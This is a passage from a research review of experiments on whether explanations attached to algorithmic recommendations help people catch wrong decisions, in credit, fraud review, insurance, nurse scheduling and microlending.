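A simpler possible reason for the small average is that people don't read the explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*. They asked people online to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw a suggestion that was right about 73% of the time, and then made a final choice. In one case, the explanation contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction.

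The results did not support the researchers' initial assumption that these people were not taking the task seriously. Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases, and those who decided fastest were no less accurate. Participants spent only about half as long on their final decision when the suggestion matched their first choice. The hidden instruction appeared in an easy case where every participant already agreed with the system, so the 87% figure probably overstates how often people ignore explanations when they have a reason to read them.

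When the suggestion contradicted people's first choice, their odds of switching to it were 6.5 times as high with a written explanation as with none, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart. Both estimates are very uncertain, with lower bounds of 2.0 and 1.2. The written explanations and bar charts came from a later round with a different prediction system, so the format may not account for the whole difference.

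People were not very selective about when they switched. Those with no experience of AI who read a written explanation switched in 76.7% of cases when the suggestion was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. People with experience were more selective, at 51.1% and 36.9%. Spillner and colleagues wonder whether the presence or general format of an explanation sometimes matters more than its content. That would fit the random highlighting and Marusich and colleagues' finding that plain explanations made people follow predictions more often without making them measurably more accurate.

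The participants were lay people judging strangers' cases for a small payment, and a loan reviewer has more reason to read the explanation. But if she also reads less when she already agrees with the recommendation, she will look least closely at the electrician's trace when she was inclined to refuse the loan anyway.

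## Whether showing the rule helps people notice that the rule is wrong

The trace of the electrician's refusal shows that a 40% limit decided her case. A reviewer still has to notice that the limit doesn't suit her, and seeing it written down could either help with that or make it look beyond question. The most direct test is *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator. People who saw the exact rule behind a credit decision challenged fewer wrong decisions than people who saw the same explanation without the rule.

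### Five applications and four explanations

The researchers recruited 8,860 UK adults online, and each judged five credit card applications while imagining they were the applicant. For each application, participants read a profile and then a message from the lender with its decision and an explanation. They could accept the decision, challenge it or answer that they didn't know. The researchers told them to treat the profile as true, warned them that the lender's algorithm could make errors, and paid them for correct answers.

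To define a correct decision, Belton and colleagues used credit files to build a small model that predicts whether someone will miss a payment in the next 12 months. Of the five applications, one was correctly accepted, one was correctly refused and three were wrongly refused, with the same kinds of error as in the electrician's case. In one wrongful refusal, the message listed a debt collection account that did not appear in the profile. In another, a single collection account outweighed everything else about an applicant who earned £180,000, had no late payments and was using 11% of their credit limit. In the last, the algorithm left out an income of £280,000 and refused the applicant over a late payment and heavy use of a small credit limit.

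Each participant saw one of four explanations, chosen at random:

- All the data: six facts about the applicant, with the average for past applicants and the source of each, and a note that the algorithm doesn't always use every fact.
- Facts used: only the facts the algorithm used in this case, with the importance of each and whether it helped or hurt the application.
- Combined: the facts used, their importance and effect, plus the averages and sources.
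- Combined plus rule: the same again, followed by the exact rule.

The applicant earning £180,000 was wrongly refused under a rule that rejected anyone with more than 0.5 collection accounts in the last 24 months, meaning one or more. Screens in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) show the same rule displayed with the correct refusal, of someone who had four collection accounts and was using 96% of their credit limit. Because the wording was identical in both cases, participants had to go back to the applicant's profile to tell whether the refusal was right.

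### Fewer challenges and more confidence

One column of the table gives the share of correct judgements among people who saw all the data. The other columns show how far the other groups' shares differed from this, in percentage points.

| | All the data | Facts used | Combined | Combined plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
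| Refusal based on a false fact | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refusal that gave one fact too much weight | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal that ignored a relevant fact | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five applications | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Would feel confident disagreeing with a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

All four groups did about equally well on the correct decisions, and more than 90% of each group caught the false fact. They differed on the errors in the algorithm's logic, where people who saw the rule did worst. But 78% of the people who saw the rule thought they had enough information, compared with 62% of those who saw all the data. A lender that chose an explanation only by asking customers whether they had enough information would therefore have chosen the one that least helped them notice errors in the logic.

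The 18-point and 20-point gaps probably overstate the effect of showing the rule, because three of the four messages also left out the favourable facts. Everyone saw the £180,000 income in the profile, but only the all-the-data message repeated it, next to the past applicants' average of £43,166. The other three messages listed only the collection account.

The two combined explanations differed only in whether they showed the rule, so comparing them isolates its effect. Showing the rule reduced correct challenges from 71% to 59% when one fact had too much weight, from 36% to 31% when the algorithm ignored the income, and from 95% to 93% when a fact was false. It hardly changed confidence, so the gain in the table came from the rest of the explanation.

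On average, people failed to challenge the three wrongful refusals 39% of the time when they saw the rule and 32% of the time when they didn't. They accepted about 95% of the correct decisions either way. An evaluation in ordinary lending could easily miss this change. If an algorithm were right in 90% of cases and people behaved the same way, showing the rule would lower accuracy by less than one percentage point.

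Explanations look better when judged by the reasons people gave for their challenges. When the refusal rested on a false fact, 69% of the challengers who had seen all the data correctly blamed the data, compared with 79% of those who had seen the rule. As a share of everyone in each group, about 64% of those shown all the data and 73% of those shown the rule both challenged the refusal and knew why it was wrong. The combined explanation did just as well without the rule, so the benefit seems to come from listing the facts the algorithm used. But for the ignored income, 31% of everyone shown all the data both challenged the refusal and knew why it was wrong, compared with 14% of those shown the rule.

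This partly supports the argument that a trace exposes false facts better than omissions. But that argument implies only that a trace will help little with an omission, whereas in this experiment people were better at catching the omission when they saw nothing about how the algorithm reached its decision.

Showing the rule also made people less likely to understand the lender's procedure. Every message stated that the tool did not make decisions on its own. When asked how the lender decided, 45% of people who saw the combined explanation without the rule correctly chose the description in which the algorithm flags risky applications for a person to review, compared with 34% of those who also saw the rule. The rule ended in "then Reject the application", which may have led people to think the algorithm made the final decision.

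### Too much to read, or the wrong thing to check

Belton and colleagues did not expect the effects to differ in this way between errors, according to the summary page for the FCA's *Credit where credit is due*. They proposed two hypotheses afterwards. One is that extra information makes errors harder to spot because people have more to read. The other is that people who see the algorithm's logic check whether the algorithm followed it, not whether the logic is sound.

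The first hypothesis draws on *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). In its experiments, people estimated the prices of New York flats using a simple statistical model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but some also saw the model's formula. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. People who saw the formula corrected this price less than those who saw only the prediction (p = 0.003), and a repeat with 750 new participants gave the same result. In a later experiment, the difference essentially disappeared when a note pointed out that the flat was unusual. The researchers concluded that the detail had overwhelmed people and they had overlooked the odd combination of rooms.

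The amount of information could explain the small differences on the false fact. The all-the-data message had six rows to check and the others had one, and slightly fewer people caught the error among six. It can't explain the results for errors of logic, because people who had the most data did best. The length of the rule doesn't explain those results well either. Showing the 19-word rule about collection accounts reduced the share of people who caught the error by 12 points, while showing the rule for the applicant with the ignored income, which was three times as long, reduced it by five. Fewer people caught the ignored-income error to begin with, but the proportional drop was still no larger for the longer rule, at about one in seven compared with one in six for the short rule.

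The second hypothesis fits better. One collection account is more than 0.5, so anyone who checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule would have found that it had, and accepted the refusal. When the fact was false, the same check would have given the right answer, because the profile showed no collection accounts and the rule should not have applied. Showing the rule therefore did little harm in that case.

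The flat-price experiments also fit this hypothesis, because a note that a flat is unusual gives people a reason to ask whether the formula suits it. In another of those experiments, people estimated every price before they saw the model. Those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than people in the earlier experiments had. Perhaps their own estimates gave them something to judge the formula against, but the comparison is between separate experiments with somewhat different procedures.

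Participants may also have noticed that the rule was crude and accepted the refusal anyway, a third possibility that neither hypothesis covers. The message warned that the lender would reconsider only for a "valid, appropriate reason", and someone might think a lender is entitled to apply a strict rule to everyone. The experiment counted such people as having missed the error. Belton and colleagues asked people why they accepted a decision, which could help to settle this, but their published breakdown covers only the people who challenged one.

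### How far the result extends

The participants were lay people playing applicants, whereas a lender's reviewer knows more about which borrowers default and has no personal interest in getting the loan approved. All three errors were wrongful refusals, which an applicant has good reason to dispute. A reviewer also has to catch wrongful approvals, which the experiment did not test.

The standard of correctness is also debatable, because a decision counted as wrong if it disagreed with the researchers' simplified model, and real lenders weigh more than the risk of a missed payment. A cautious person could defend refusing the applicant with the £280,000 income, who had stated that income themselves, had paid off 2% of their credit and was using 80% of their limit. This may be why only about half of even the best group challenged the refusal. The rule's effect on decisions about the applicant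 earning £180,000 is more convincing, because that applicant's other facts were nearly all favourable.

Every group saw an explanation with each decision, because Belton and colleagues thought it would be uninformative to ask people to judge a decision without any information about how the lender made it. The experiment therefore shows that including the rule made a fuller explanation worse, but not whether people would have done better with a recommendation alone.

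*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) did include that comparison. In the study, 288 people decided on eight loan requests with no help, with a bare recommendation, or with one of four kinds of explanation, including rules. The improvement in accuracy that Cau and Spano highlight came from counterfactuals, which people found harder to understand. However, an average over right and wrong predictions, such as the finding on rules in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, could hide a change that affects only the wrong ones, as in the FCA experiment.

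Each kind of error appeared in only one application, so the details of that application might explain the result. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in a much wider range of material. They had a language model write out its reasoning towards a verdict on 400 moral situations, each consisting of a picture and a short text. Then they removed a key step, inserted a contradiction, invented a detail or left the reasoning alone. Each of 800 people read one example and said whether the reasoning contained an error.

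| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 15.5% | 4.21 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 |

People missed most of the omissions even though the question prompted them to look for errors. The subject is far from lending, but the results make it less likely that the ignored income was hard to catch only because of that applicant's particular finances. Omissions were also the most common fault in unaltered reasoning from six models. Confident wording lowered detection further but did not change how much people agreed with the verdict or trusted the model. A rule with an exact threshold sounds certain, which may have contributed to the FCA result, but Belton and colleagues did not vary the wording.

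### Learning the system's weights

Participants in the FCA experiment judged five applications, but a loan reviewer may see the same rule every working day. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) studied how repeated explanations change the weight people give to each fact, and whether the change lasts.

In the paper's first study, 607 lay people played a lending game. They saw ten traits of a borrower, such as patience and competitiveness, and chose whether to lend 10 units of money. Players who lent ended up with 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing if not. The borrowers were real people who had already chosen whether to repay in an earlier study. Players made 10 decisions alone and 20 with an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay. One group also saw feature attributions next to the predictions. Players then judged the first 10 borrowers again without help.

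| Share of decisions that maximised earnings | Alone | With the AI | Alone again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Prediction with feature attribution | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The attributions made players worse at the game, mainly in their decisions about highly competitive borrowers. Players were already less willing to lend to competitive borrowers. The attributions showed that competitiveness also counted against borrowers in the model's predictions, and players who saw this gave the trait more than three times as much weight as before. When the model predicted that one of the most competitive borrowers would repay, these players refused to lend 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for players who saw only the prediction. The players who saw attributions were in effect counting competitiveness twice, because the prediction already took it into account.

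The explanation in this experiment led people to override good advice, whereas the one in the FCA experiment led them to accept bad advice. In both, people seem to have given too much weight to whatever the explanation emphasised. The rule about collection accounts contained nothing in the applicant's favour, so giving it too much weight favoured the refusal. A feature attribution lists considerations on both sides, so a reader can focus on one that counts against the recommendation. Neither experiment tested this interpretation.

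The change lasted after the explanations were gone. When players judged the original borrowers again, those who had seen attributions still gave competitiveness about two and a half times its original weight. But they had more trouble unlearning their mistakes. At the start they had relied most on how agreeable a borrower was, though this barely affected the model's predictions. They relied on it less while the attributions were on the screen, then went back to their old habit.

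A second study found a similar pattern among 153 professionals from the German property industry. They estimated how much a flat's city, a balcony and the local share of Green voters each added to or subtracted from its price per square metre. Those who then priced eight flats with an AI's predictions and attributions changed these estimates by an average of 299 euros. Those who saw only the predictions changed theirs by 165 euros, about as much as those who received no help. When the professionals were confident in a belief, an attribution that pointed the same way influenced them roughly three times as much as one that pointed the other way.

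The professionals also applied what they had learned to the wrong market. The attributions described Frankfurt and Cologne, where a low share of Green voters was associated with lower prices. They were asked to value a flat in a district with a similarly low share in Chemnitz, an eastern city with a very different market. Those who had seen attributions estimated 3,140 euros per square metre on average, while those who had seen only predictions estimated 5,141 euros. The attributions changed the professionals' reasoning but did not measurably change the accuracy of their estimates.

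Bauer and colleagues tested feature attributions, and a displayed rule may not have the same lasting effect. If it does, the electrician's reviewer could find it even harder to notice that the 40% limit is too strict. She needs her own sense of how risky such borrowers are, and months of reading the limit beside each refusal could bring that sense into line with it.

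## Whether professional experience helps: auditing, fraud review and insurance

Most experiments on explanations have used lay people. Professional reviewers know things that aren't in the file and have seen how similar cases turned out, but they also work quickly and may have stopped questioning a system they use every day. They seem to dispute a system's reasons more than novices do, but there is much less evidence that the reasons help them catch its mistakes.

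### Explanations before and after the advice

The insolvency experiment by Arnold and colleagues is one of the larger studies of professionals. It compared 64 partners and managers with 82 less senior staff, who counted as novices although they also worked in insolvency. All made a complex judgement using a working expert system. Earlier researchers, including Ye and Johnson in their study of auditors, had mostly simulated their systems and offered explanations only after the system reached a conclusion.

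While the user was still entering facts, this system could also explain in general terms how it related one fact to another. After making a recommendation, it could explain how it had reached it. In the electrician's case, the system might display an explanation of why lenders compare repayments with income as the reviewer typed in the existing repayments. The explanation after the recommendation would be the trace of rule 12.

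Novices opened the explanations shown before the recommendation more often than experts did, and read more definitions. Experts more often opened the explanations shown after it, and preferred explanations of procedure. Perhaps novices need help understanding the question, while experts already understand it and want to see how the system answered it.

The experts were therefore reading the information needed to check the recommendation. But the more of these explanations they read, the more closely they followed the system. As with Ye and Johnson's auditors, this doesn't show that they checked the reasoning. They also chose which explanations to open, so some may have been looking for confirmation of advice they already meant to take.

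The timing of explanations may matter for design. An explanation given before the recommendation can't serve as an argument for it. A lender could give the backing for the 40% limit first, so that the reviewer would know the rule's purpose before she saw the refusal. It is an open question whether she would then notice more often that the rule didn't fit.

### Experts who argued back

Nah and Benbasat (2004), in *Knowledge-based Support in a Group Decision Making Context*, found experts harder to persuade. They recruited 18 professionals who regularly made commercial loan decisions and 27 business students trained in accounting. Participants assessed a fictitious company's loan application by rating six aspects of its finances and management from 1 to 10. They did this alone, then in groups of three with a simulated expert system, then alone again.

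The system gave conclusions about the company's finances without recommending approval or refusal. The groups could ask why each conclusion mattered and how the system had reached it. Six senior analysts provided the system's content, and their agreed ratings also served as the correct answers. The table shows how far the groups' final ratings were from the analysts' ratings, summed over all six questions.

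| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the senior analysts' ratings, with the system | 6.8 | 4.9 |
| Reduction in distance since the members' first ratings | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| Members' remaining disagreement with their own group's ratings | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Rated usefulness of the system (higher is better) | 4.7 | 5.5 |

Experts and novices had started about equally far from the senior analysts, so the novices moved more. One expert's objection shows how someone might resist the system's advice. The system had concluded that the company was accepting lower sales relative to its assets in return for a higher profit margin, which the expert called "a dangerous conclusion". He agreed that sales were low relative to assets, but he thought bad management might be the reason and the margin could have some other cause. In Toulmin's terms, he accepted the data but rejected the warrant, which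 he could do only because the system had stated the inference.

The experts did worse than the novices by the study's own standard, though. Nah and Benbasat suggest that experts have more of their self-image invested in their judgements and use their knowledge to defend them. That may be right, but the system's conclusions matched the benchmark, so any expert who disagreed with them moved away from the "correct" answer, however good the objection. The gap between experts and novices was also small, about a third of a point per question.

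Every group had both the system's conclusions and its explanations, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The group discussion may also have caused some of the change in judgements. However, Nah and Benbasat cite an earlier experiment of theirs in which the explanations were mainly responsible for the change in groups' judgements.

These results are compatible with those of the insolvency experiment. Nah and Benbasat compared experts with novices, while the finding about adherence comes from comparing experts who read more explanations with experts who read fewer. Experts could be hard to persuade in general and still be persuaded most by explanations of how the system reached its conclusion. Neither study shows what experts would have done if the system had been wrong.

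What people learn from experience also depends partly on the software they have used. *Can Knowledge-Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?* (Arnold, Collier and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier research on auditors with about six years' experience. When these auditors had to identify a client's business risks without software, those from firms that used restrictive systems did much worse than those from firms that allowed more discretion.

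Explanations might counteract this loss of skill. In the 2018 experiment, 67 novice accountants worked through six re-enacted client cases over three days. Those who were automatically given explanations came to organise the subject more as experts do than those who had to ask for them. Explanations could therefore be worth showing as training even if they don't improve the immediate decision. But people may also learn lessons that don't hold elsewhere, as the German property professionals did when they applied what they had learned about Frankfurt and Cologne to Chemnitz.

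### The same three fraud analysts in two experiments

Records of which online payments turned out to be fraudulent are a better standard of correctness than a panel of experts. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts who already used an online retailer's fraud-detection system. The analysts reviewed real payments to the retailer for which the system's model had made uncertain predictions.

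The participants first reviewed 200 payments with only the transaction details and the customer's history, then another 200 with the model's fraud score added. Next, they reviewed 900 with the score and a feature attribution, which listed six facts and showed them in red if they raised the score or green if they lowered it. Three methods, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, each supplied the attributions for 300 of these payments.

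The score made the analysts faster but reduced their accuracy from 62% to 51%, barely better than guessing. With explanations, accuracy was between 57% and 60%, but the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant.

The experiment also included a much higher share of fraud than the analysts' normal work, so their experience of fraud rates probably counted against them. Jesus and colleagues selected the payments so that half were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of the payments the retailer ordinarily reviewed. When the analysts had the score, they approved about 77% of payments, which would be sensible in their usual work but is far too many when half are fraudulent.

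Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), repeated the test with the same three analysts, the same retailer and new payments. They kept the fraud rate at 15%, used 500 payments for each display, and let the analysts escalate doubtful payments to a senior colleague, as the analysts could at work. They also added two dummy explanations, one listing facts picked at random and the other listing facts that could not matter, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

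They judged the decisions mainly by their cost to the retailer. They assumed that approving a fraudulent $100 payment costs the retailer $300, because it loses the goods, refunds the cardholder, pays fees and attracts more fraud. They assumed that blocking a legitimate $100 payment costs $80, made up of $50 for an even chance of losing the sale and $30 for a one-in-ten chance of losing a customer whose future orders would be worth $300. The measure is the total of these costs divided by what the retailer would have earned from perfect decisions.

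| Display | Accuracy, first study | Seconds per payment, first study | Accuracy, second study | Seconds per payment, second study | Revenue lost, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
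| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| With random facts | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant facts | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In the second study, the score raised analysts' accuracy by almost six points and saved 28 seconds per payment. Adding an explanation made no significant difference to accuracy or to the revenue lost, but SHAP slowed the analysts by 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter by 14. Analysts made much the same decisions with the dummy explanations as with the real ones.

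Amarasinghe and colleagues call this conclusion drastically different from that of the first study, by Jesus and colleagues. They say the first study found that explanations significantly improved accuracy, but Jesus and colleagues did not report that. The clearest reversal is in the effect of the score, which reduced accuracy when half the payments were fraudulent and raised it when fraud occurred at its natural rate.

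Accuracy is a poor guide here. With fraud at 15%, an analyst who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than these analysts were with any display. But if fraudulent and legitimate orders were equally large, that analyst would lose about 13% of revenue, more than these analysts lost with any display. The score improved accuracy mainly because the analysts wrongly blocked fewer legitimate payments (12.0%, down from 18.7%). They caught about half of the frauds with or without it, and because missed frauds are the more expensive mistakes, the revenue lost hardly changed.

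With the real explanations, the analysts caught 38% to 41% of the frauds, compared with 49% when they had only the score. Each display included only about 75 frauds, so the drop could be due to chance, but the results showed no sign of the improvement that supporters of checkable reasons would expect.

The times include ten extra minutes that Amarasinghe and colleagues added for each escalation. The score cut escalations from 5.9% of payments to 2.2%, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. The analysts may also have become faster with practice, because they worked through the stages in a fixed order, but practice can't explain why they slowed down again when the explanations appeared.

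Explanations made the analysts more confident. They were sure of 12% of their decisions with the payment details alone and 24% with the score, and explanations added more than ten percentage points to that. Dummy explanations left them less confident than real ones did, and they rated the dummy explanations as much poorer information. The analysts could evidently tell a sensible explanation from a useless one, but the sensible ones didn't lead to better decisions.

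In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked to see how the highlighted facts related to past decisions. This is close to asking for backing, which a feature attribution lacks. The two experiments are good evidence against coloured lists of influential facts in this job, but weaker evidence about explanations of why those facts matter.

Explanations have helped professionals in other fields. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reports preregistered experiments in manufacturing and medicine in which heat maps improved people's performance. A heat map marks a place on an image where a trained person can judge at once whether something is wrong. The route drawn on a large maze helped for a similar reason. But a fraud analyst who reads that an order's shipping address raised its score still has to work out whether the order is fraudulent.

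### Reading the reason and checking the plan

A reviewer who reads an explanation may spend less time on the case itself. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, recorded where 16 staff at a German hospital looked. Twelve were ward managers or assistant ward managers who regularly planned shifts, and four were nurses.

The software proposed changes to a shift plan for a ward of 22 nurses, such as giving someone the day off when it forecast too many staff. Participants accepted or declined six proposals without explanations and six with them, in random order. Each explanation was a short phrase naming the main benefit of the change, such as less overstaffing. It came from the calculation that produced the proposal, so it was faithful but incomplete.

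| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time on the proposals (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of viewing time on the shift plan (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Proposals accepted, out of six (mean) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence, out of 7 (mean) | 5.69 | 5.75 |

On average, participants looked at the proposals for 14 seconds longer and at the plan for 20 seconds less, and both changes were statistically significant. Acceptance and confidence barely changed. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the explanations "substituted for" independent checking, and that participants treated them as reassurance.

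That reading is plausible, but there is another. A planner who reads that a change reduces overstaffing knows which day and shift to look at, so she may need less time to check it. The case for checkable reasons depends on explanations saving effort in this way. Testing planners with wrong proposals would help distinguish the two readings, because a planner who was only reassured would accept more of them. The study did not measure whether the proposals people accepted were good. Participants still spent nearly two-thirds of their viewing time on the plan, and any extra text on the screen will draw some attention away from the rest.

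The planners' comments show where their experience mattered. Several pointed out that the software did not take into account nurses' personal wishes about their shifts. A phrase about overstaffing can be correct and still omit that the nurse had asked to work that day. A ward manager may well know about the request, but she may be less likely to think of it if the phrase makes her check the schedule less closely.

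Most participants who engaged with the explanations liked them, and some said they would be more willing to act on the advice. Three participants never noticed the explanations. Another thought the explanations would be most useful to less experienced planners, which fits the lower usefulness ratings from experts in Nah and Benbasat's study.

### Theories that claims staff form for themselves

People who receive no explanation often make up their own. Benk, Weibel and Ferrario (2022), in *Creative Uses of AI Systems and their Explanations*, interviewed 14 employees of a Swiss insurance company, including five who used software to classify claims. These five typed in a description of the damage, and a language-processing model assigned the claim to a category.

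Four of the five believed that the software searched for keywords. Some had changed how they wrote to suit it, for example by putting a keyword before the description. One said that the system became confused "when one writes too much". Others wrote as much as possible to help the colleagues who would handle the claim next. If the company later trained a new model on these descriptions, the training data would reflect the staff's mistaken belief about how the software worked.

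An explanation might have corrected the keyword theory, but Benk and colleagues warn that the wrong kind could strengthen it. If an explanation highlighted the most influential words, an experienced user who already believed the system relied on keywords would take those words for keywords, even if the explanation was accurate.

When the researchers showed the staff mock-ups of explanations, all five said they would welcome them. Some added that they wouldn't have time to read them for every claim, and one thought they would mainly help new colleagues. The staff trusted the process around the software rather than the software itself, because a claims manager would correct a wrong category later. That protects the company as long as the managers do check, but it gives the person who first sees the recommendation less reason to question it.

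The insurer's modelling staff used explanations differently. Some built a complex pricing model, used SHAP to find which facts interacted in it, and added those interactions to a simpler model that they could inspect directly. Unlike a claims handler with a customer on the phone, they had time to test their findings against data.

### Whether to explain a fraud flag

Dutch insurers disagree about whether claims handlers should see any explanation of why a model flagged a claim as suspicious. For *The Role of Explainable AI in Fraud Detection of Insurance Claims*, van den Berg, Gerlings and colleagues (2023) interviewed five experts from four organisations. A claims handler reviews each flagged claim and may pass it to a fraud investigator, who decides independently and has to collect evidence.

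Some companies give the claims handler a risk level and a short explanation in plain language. The explanation might be that the price is unusual for that type of claim, or that the same bank account appeared in another policyholder's claim. One interviewee described explanations that include the earlier claim's number, so the handler can open that claim and check whether the match is relevant.

Other companies put the most suspicious claims first but withhold the reasons and expect staff to investigate from scratch, because a list of suspicious factors might narrow what they look for. An ethicist at one insurer worried that seeing all the factors would bias staff before they had begun. Staff still know that the model flagged the claim, so hiding the reasons removes only part of the influence. Hiding them also makes it harder for a handler to tell a customer why the company is asking for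 more documents.

The case for withholding reasons is stronger if the reasons look equally convincing for honest and fraudulent claims. Van den Berg and colleagues cite research that found very similar feature attributions for both, because the model flagged both on similar grounds. Similarly, the invented system B's arguments were almost as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. Such explanations can still direct an investigator to the right invoice, but they shouldn't make her more certain that the customer is lying.

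Both policies rest on reasonable guesses about how handlers will react. None of the interviewees' accounts includes a comparison of results under the two.

### Small samples and no trial in insurance

There appears to be no published trial in which underwriters or claims handlers decided cases with a recommendation, some with reasons and some without. The nearest studies ask other questions:

- Liu (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Customer Acquisition in Retail Financial Services*, analysed a large randomised experiment at a Chinese insurance agency, where some sales agents received an AI estimate of each customer's demand for insurance. The experiment tested the estimate, not reasons for it.
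- Gruber, Handel and colleagues (2020), in *Managing Intelligence*, studied agents who used a decision tool to help Americans choose health insurance. They too examined the tool as a whole.
- Wu (2024), in *Situation Awareness-Based Evaluation Framework for Quality of Machine Learning Explanations*, worked with actuaries, who set prices for whole classes of customers. A questionnaire tested their awareness of a pricing model's behaviour when they had SHAP explanations.

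In a survey of 350 senior underwriters in the United States and Britain, 51% of those who used AI said its greatest contribution was saving time on administration, and 21% said it had improved the quality of their decisions (*Underwriters say AI is saving time, not improving decisions*, Insurance Business, 2026). These figures are a rough guide to underwriters' opinions of AI tools in general, and a company that sells underwriting software published the survey.

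It is unknown whether giving reasons for a recommendation makes insurance staff better or worse at catching a wrong one. The results of the fraud-analyst experiments may not carry over to insurance, because a payment takes about a minute to review, while an insurance investigation can involve documents, phone calls and other insurers. Reasons might be more useful when staff have time to follow them up, but they might also do more harm if an early suspicion shapes every later question.

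Among the studies of professionals, only the fraud experiments compared decisions with actual outcomes, and their explanations were feature attributions rather than arguments. The studies that gave fuller reasons measured adherence to the recommendations, or closeness to the opinions of the experts behind the system. None of the studies of professionals gave the same wrong recommendations to lay people as well, which would be necessary to measure how much experience helps.

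Their samples are also too small to rule out effects that matter. The second fraud experiment compared 500 payments with another 500, which gives a margin of error of about five percentage points on accuracy, so it could not have detected a gain of one point, the average in Haag's meta-analysis. More payments would narrow that margin, but the results would still describe the same three people. That may be enough for this retailer, because those three were all the analysts available for the work. Another company's analysts might have different habits, and three people are too few to estimate how much such habits vary.

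The Dutch insurers are well placed to run the missing trial, because both policies it would compare are already in use. A company could randomly choose which flagged claims arrive with reasons, then compare the two groups by how many frauds the investigators proved, how many honest customers they investigated and how long they took. To learn about the frauds its model misses, it would also have to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims.

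## What happened when loan evaluators saw the algorithm's reasons

In two field experiments of a kind that insurance lacks, working loan evaluators received an algorithm's recommendations, sometimes with its reasons and sometimes without. When they saw the reasons, evaluators made better decisions than the algorithm, which lay people have seldom done. These results are the best evidence that explanations can help professionals, although the benefit depended on what else the evaluators could see.

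### A fuller file and the algorithm's reasons

Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, worked with a large Asian company that makes very small loans. They gave evaluators either a smaller or a larger file on each applicant. The smaller file had 12 facts, such as income, home ownership and payment history with other microlenders. The larger one added about 60 more, including online shopping, tobacco and alcohol purchases, phone use, spending on online games, and how often the applicant visited shopping centres, cinemas or hospitals. Lu and Zhang also varied whether evaluators worked with the algorithm and whether they saw an explanation of its decisions.

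The idea came from psychological theories that distinguish quick, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Lu and Zhang expected a complicated file to make evaluators think harder, and an explanation to give them an example of careful reasoning to follow. The W. P. Carey School of Business (2025), in *Better together*, published these default rates:

| Who decided | Information | Loans that defaulted |
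|---|---|---|
| Evaluators, before the company used AI | The company's usual file | 12.8% |
| Evaluators alone | Larger file | 10.6% |
| Algorithm alone | Larger file | 5.2% |
| Evaluators with the algorithm and its explanations | Larger file | 3.1% |

The fall in the default rate from 5.2% to 3.1% means 21 fewer defaults in every 1,000 loans. The evaluators' own rate was 10.6%. Most of the improvement on that came from the algorithm, but the last two percentage points came from people correcting it.

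Evaluators improved on the algorithm only when they had both the larger file and the explanations. Those with the larger file and a recommendation without an explanation did no better than the algorithm alone, so the explanation probably accounts for most of the two-point gain. This result is much more favourable than the one-point average gain in accuracy in Haag's meta-analysis, though a default rate and a share of correct decisions are different measures.

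Lu and Zhang think that evaluators who had both the explanation and the larger file began to rethink the case. A fact named in the explanation led them to others they had overlooked, which could correct the algorithm's mistake. In a hypothetical case, the algorithm counts frequent hospital visits against an applicant. An evaluator with the larger file might notice that the visits fall on every working day and that the applicant's phone is busiest during the breaks of a nursing shift, suggesting that the applicant is a nurse. With only 12 facts, she would have nothing to connect the visits to. Evaluators contributed most when the facts of a case formed no consistent pattern, while the algorithm could handle borderline cases.

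The evaluators also reduced a gender bias. The algorithm relied heavily on online gaming to judge creditworthiness, and men are more likely to play. An evaluator who sees gaming listed among the main factors can ask what it has to do with repaying a loan, even if the explanation doesn't mention gender. The abstract of *1 + 1 > 2?* reports that gender gaps shrank but gives no figure.

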